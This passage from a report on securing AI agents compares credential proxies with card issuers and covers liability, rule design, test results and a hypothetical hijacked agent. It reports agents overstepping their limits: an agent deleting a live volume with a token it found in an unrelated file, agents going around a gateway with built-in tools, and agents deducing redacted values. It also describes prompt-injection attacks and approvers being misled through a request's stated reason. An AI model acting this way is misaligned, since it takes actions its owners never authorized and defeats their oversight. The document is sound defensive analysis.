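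The incentive argument for card liability is also a strong argument for making the AI provider bear losses from clear errors. The provider can change the model, add a confirmation step or refuse risky purchases, and it can spread the cost over many customers. If an agent makes a million purchases averaging $60, and one in a thousand is wrong and can't be returned, the total loss is $60,000, or six cents per purchase. A provider could include that in its fee, whereas an individual who loses $640 on a useless trip may have no way to recover it.

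Providers would need some protection against false claims, and a mandate helps by recording the conditions the user signed. That record supports the user if the agent broke a condition, and lets the provider contest a claim if the agent met them all and the user simply had second thoughts. Losses from hidden instructions are harder to assign, because a shop that planted them should pay but may have disappeared with the money. If it has, the provider is usually better able than the user to make the agent resist such instructions.

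Existing law makes it difficult for users to recover losses from the provider. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought customers might bring claims for negligence or a defective product, but doubted that many would do so over small purchases. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and online services often require arbitration and prohibit class actions, terms that users have little power to negotiate.

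Some of a provider's interests may conflict with the user's. An agent could stay within the price limit and still favor a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission. A human agent normally has to disclose such a conflict and get the customer's consent, but it is uncertain whether that duty applies to shopping software. Symposium participants suggested that hiding the commission might count as a deceptive practice under consumer protection law.

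The Consumer Bankers Association would rather start with private rules than new legislation. The rules would bind agent developers and marketplaces as well as merchants and banks, much as card network rules bind members now. A network could then require an agent's provider to reimburse a purchase that violated a signed mandate, and remove the provider if it refused. Card networks could collect the money through their existing contracts and payment channels if the agent had joined the network and the purchase went through it.

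## Rules a credential proxy can enforce, and those it cannot

Every request that needs a real key has to pass through the credential proxy. The proxy can therefore check each request against the owner's rules and withhold the key if the request breaks them, much as a card issuer declines a charge. OneCLI, for example, applies its rules before it adds a credential, and the service never receives a blocked request. The comparison with card payments is strongest here, because the proxy adds a checkpoint that most API providers lack.

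### One rule and one refused request

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes a general design for such a checkpoint. It is one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard. One component decides whether to allow a request and never handles credentials, while another handles credentials and makes no decisions, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the other. The draft describes three ways to use a credential:

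- In Model A, a proxy adds the real credential to the agent's request.
- In Model B, the agent receives a narrow token that expires within seconds or minutes.
- In Model C, the agent receives the real key, and the broker cancels it after the task.

Hartman prefers Model B, which spares each call the detour through a proxy. To make a stolen token useless, Model B ties it to a second secret, with which the agent must sign each request. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues for Model A instead, because most services don't check such signatures and would accept the token from a thief. Posta's company, Solo.io, sells a version of agentgateway, an open-source proxy that follows Model A. A call goes through it like this:

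1. The agent sends its request with a signed identity token that names the user it works for.
2. Agentgateway verifies the identity token and applies the rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, agentgateway looks up that user's credential for the service, adds it and forwards the request.
4. The agent receives the service's reply but not the credential.

The manual page agentgateway's *Authorization* shows the second step with a test service and two rules:

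```
jwt.sub == 'alice'
request.method == 'GET'
```

The first rule allows only requests made for Alice. The second allows only GET requests, which retrieve data, so it blocks POST requests, which usually create or change something.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| No identity token | 401 (caller not identified) |
| GET with Bob's valid token | 403 (refused) |
| GET with Alice's valid token | 200 (success) |
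| POST with Alice's valid token | 403 (refused) |

The same two rules would suit the coding agent that looks up Stripe charges. Stripe uses GET requests to look up charges and POST requests to refund them, so the proxy would block the refund described in the hidden instructions, even if the Stripe key permitted refunds.

### From the caller's identity to the log

The proxy first has to identify the caller. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that also checks which person the agent is working for. Users sign every message with a secret key, and each of the agent's calls must refer to the latest verified message. If a stranger in a shared chat claims to be the owner, the gateway can tell from the signature that the claim is false. This could have prevented the leak of 124 email records described earlier, because the person who asked for them wasn't the owner. It wouldn't help if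 the owner asked for a summary of the mailbox and one of the emails contained hidden instructions, since the agent would then be acting with the owner's authority.

The proxy can next check where a request is going. Anthropic runs a proxy for Claude in Slack that adds a credential for some hosts, forwards requests to others without one, and blocks the rest. But a rule based on hosts can allow too much. All Google Cloud customers share the address storage.googleapis.com, so Anthropic warns that a rule permitting it doesn't limit whose projects Claude can reach. An attacker could give the agent's account access to a storage folder and get the agent to copy files there.

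Rules about method and path, like the GET rule, work when an API gives each operation its own address. They don't work for the Model Context Protocol, where every tool call is a POST request to the same address. Agentgateway therefore reads the message and matches the tool's name (Jausovec, 2026, *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*). It removes forbidden tools from the list the agent receives, and checks each call in case the agent tries one anyway. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the server's operator may add a dangerous tool later.

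A tool's name doesn't always show what a call will do. In Jausovec's example, a tool called "deploy" might change either staging or production, depending on the call's arguments. Tool rules in agentgateway don't have access to those arguments, so the owner needs a different kind of rule or a separate inspection service.

Deno's *Claw Patrol* describes a gateway of the same name that the company built to inspect contents more closely. Deno wanted agents to read a production database around the clock but never to run DROP TABLE, which deletes a table. Claw Patrol can allow database commands that begin with "select," which retrieve data, and refuse others. Writing such a rule takes some expertise, because a "select" command can call a function that reads files on the database server. Deno's *Rules* includes a separate rule that blocks such functions by name. Claw Patrol can't inspect what an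 agent does inside an SSH session, a remote command line.

With a similar rule, a proxy could have refused the request that deleted the PocketOS volume. The rule would only have needed to match Railway's operation for deleting volumes, without checking whether the volume held live data.

The proxy can also limit how often an agent acts. An owner can use OneCLI's *Create a policy rule* to allow a fixed number of requests per hour or day, and Maiti's proxies limited the rate and size of requests. Limiting how much money an agent moves is harder, since ten refunds might total $50 or $50,000. The proxy would have to find the amount in each request and keep a running total. If a refund request to Stripe gives no amount, Stripe refunds the whole charge, so a rule that only refuses amounts above $50 would let the request through.

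The proxy can hold requests that a rule can't judge until a person reviews them. Deno suggests giving the person 90 seconds to respond and setting the agent's time limit to 240 seconds, so that the agent doesn't time out first. If nobody answers, Claw Patrol refuses the request. Hartman would approve low-risk requests automatically, send moderate ones to a person's phone, and require a security key for destructive ones. To keep people from approving everything by habit, he suggests adding pauses after several approvals in a row and occasionally sending harmless requests that look suspicious. He acknowledges that these measures can't fully solve the problem.

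The person approving a request also has to decide what it is for. In Hartman's design, the agent submits a reason with each request, such as "Post weekly standup summary." A hijacked agent can write anything there, so it could use the reason to mislead the approver. The automatic rules must ignore the reason, and Hartman concludes that this removes the danger, but the approver still sees it.

Finally, the proxy records what happened. Hartman's log entry includes the agent, the service, the action, the decision and the approver. He would keep the log where the proxy can't alter it, and issue no credentials when logging fails. The fnox log records the method, host, path and credential name but not the request body, so it would show that an agent had sent a refund request without showing the amount.

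### Tests of policy checks

The best measurements come from *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for tracking work, and told them what not to do. Some agents also worked behind a proxy that checked requests and removed protected data from replies. Redpanda, where the researchers work, uses a similar system in production. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through.

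| Result in the main comparison | Instructions only | Instructions and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Trials in which the agent did the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The proxy prevented nearly all the failures. Agents finished fewer tasks with it, though many of the tasks they finished without it had involved a violation. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points with the proxy (95 percent interval 9.5 to 35.2).

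Removing data from replies didn't always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent worked out an exact protected value it had never received and included it in its final answer. In another, the agent used the number of records left after filtering as a clue. An agent that can ask how many hidden salaries exceed $100,000, then $110,000 and so on can find a salary without reading it. The test also left out human approval and cumulative limits, so it provides little evidence of how well those work.

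Kodathala tested the aiAuthZ gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the agents made for the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, much as a card issuer can wrongly decline a valid purchase. Two attacks succeeded under a defense that doesn't need a gateway, which marks outside text so that the model can recognize it. Seven calls are too few to estimate a failure rate.

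### Keeping the agent from going around the proxy

A proxy can only apply rules to traffic that reaches it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in tools for files, web access and the command line switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* describes another way around the proxy, in which an agent uses a credential that the proxy didn't supply. The PocketOS agent did something like this when it found a Railway token in an unrelated file. If it had also been able to connect directly to the internet, its request would have bypassed even a proxy with a perfect rule against deletions.

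The owner therefore has to block every other route, for instance with a firewall or a sandbox whose only connection is to the proxy. In fnox's sandbox, even a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything but the proxy. The proxy must also refuse any request its rules don't cover. Claw Patrol allows a request if no rule matches it, so its users have to add a final rule that blocks everything else.

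### Protecting the proxy's own memory

The agent also must not be able to read the proxy's memory, which holds the real keys. Anthropic suggests running the proxy outside the agent's environment. Fnox blocks other programs from reading its memory, but it runs on the same machine as the agent. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* warns that even separate containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw could expose the keys.

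Attackers may also reach the proxy without going through the agent. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, a program that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. A card network's vault also concentrates secrets, but a specialist company guards it, whereas a proxy's owner may be a small software team.

Encrypting the stored credentials helps only if an attacker who takes over the program can't also decrypt them. The second part of Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (2026) compares three arrangements for the component that stores users' credentials:

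| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls that component can read |
|---|---|
| The decryption key is stored in the same cluster of machines | Every credential, including later ones, even after leaving |
| A separate key service decrypts on request | Every credential while the attack lasts, but the service logs each decryption and the owner can cut off access |
| A second component must also approve each decryption for a verified user | Only credentials that current user requests unlock |

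The third arrangement loses its advantage if the attacker takes over both components. It is also slower and gives the owner another system to maintain.

### Writing rules for each API

A proxy that checks contents has to parse the format of every API it handles, and Hartman lists this among Model A's weaknesses. Millstone and colleagues use a separate connector for each service to translate requests into terms a rule can use, such as "update this issue." If a connector's author left out an operation, the proxy must refuse it or another control must cover it.

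A single rule can take a lot of work to enforce. Anthropic, for example, prohibits agents from creating new Google Cloud credentials, which could outlast the agent's session. It blocks nearly 40 services outright. On the others, it blocks methods by name, such as those that begin with "generate" and end with "Token," with an exception for one harmless method that fits the pattern. Google can add or rename methods at any time, so somebody has to keep the list current. A company that needs one of the blocked services has to switch off the whole rule for that connection.

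A small error in a rule can also let through requests that it should block. Agentgateway's manual gives the example of a rule meant to refuse everyone outside the engineering group. If a caller's identity token contains no group, the comparison fails and the rule lets the caller through. The manual recommends requiring membership of the group instead.

If a service can enforce a limit itself, the owner should usually set it there rather than in the proxy. Red Hat's *The last mile* points out that this leaves fewer components to trust. A limit at the service also applies to an agent that bypasses the proxy. Some limits can only be set at the service. For example, Anthropic says its connectors have no setting for which folders or projects Claude can reach inside a tool, so the owner has to restrict the account Claude uses.

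### How a proxy differs from an issuer

In some respects a proxy is better placed than a card issuer to enforce rules. The issuer sees that a customer spent $120 at a boot shop but not which boots they bought, whereas a proxy can read the whole request. A proxy can also be much stricter, because an issuer has to allow anything a customer might reasonably buy, while the owner of an agent that only looks up charges can forbid everything else.

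A credential proxy sees only its owner's traffic, so it cannot know that an unfamiliar email address has received stolen files from ten other companies. A card issuer, by contrast, can learn from thousands of other customers that thieves are using a certain shop. A provider that ran proxies for many customers could pool such warnings. Hartman considers hosted proxies but mainly discusses keeping each customer's rules and credentials separate from those of other customers.

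A proxy often can't determine the purpose of a permitted request, such as whether the agent is reading a customer's record to answer that customer or to gather data for an attacker. Issuers have a similar problem when a payer has been tricked, but each charge at least has an amount and a payee. Kodathala also acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can be harmful in combination. All the calls in the series pass through the proxy, but most of the rules described here check each call separately.

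A credential proxy has no control over a request once it has forwarded it. It can't make a mail provider recall a message or a merchant return money, because its operator has no such agreement with those companies. The operator also doesn't owe the credential's owner anything for a bad request the proxy let through. A company that runs its own proxy bears the loss, so it has the same incentive as a card issuer to prevent misuse, but no other party shares the loss.

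### Three placeholders in one hijacked agent

Suppose a small company's agent orders supplies, writes to customers and manages the company's servers. It holds placeholders for a shopping token limited to $200 at one merchant, an account that can send email, and administrator rights to the company's cloud services. On Friday evening it reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them for 50 hours before anyone notices.

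The company's proxy rules would work as follows:

- The agent may place one order a day, for at most $40.
- It may send five emails an hour, without attachments, to 30 listed customers and colleagues.
- It may read the servers' status and logs, and run up to four test machines at $5 an hour each. The proxy refuses all other cloud requests.

All the figures here are illustrative:

| Credential | Worst outcome with substitution alone | Worst outcome with proxy rules added | What remains |
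|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping token | $200 of unwanted goods | $120 of unwanted goods, from one order each on Friday, Saturday and Sunday | A small loss that the company may recover by returning the goods |
| Permission to send email | Thousands of messages to anyone, with any private information the agent has read | 250 messages to people on the list | False payment instructions or private information sent to a listed person, with no way to take the messages back |
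| Cloud administration rights | Deleted servers and backups, a copied customer database, a new administrator account for the attacker, and a $50,000 bill for 200 machines | A $1,000 bill for four machines, and everything in the logs exposed to the agent | Passwords or customer data in the logs, and any harmful request that the rules permit by mistake |

The rules make little difference to the shopping token, because the worst outcome was already small. They make the most difference to the cloud credential, but its rules also take the most work to write, and an error in them would do the most harm.

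The email rule lets the agent write only to people the company knows, but an attacker might control a listed customer's mailbox. The agent could then read a password in the server logs and email it there. Both requests would pass, because the cloud rule permits reading logs and the email rule permits writing to that customer. To stop this, the proxy would have to recognize the password or trace it from one service to the other.

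The company could reduce the danger more simply by using a cloud account that can only read server status and run test machines, instead of one with administration rights. The cloud provider would then refuse a deletion even if the agent found a way around the proxy. The proxy would still be useful for limits the provider doesn't offer, such as how many test machines the agent can run or whom it can email.
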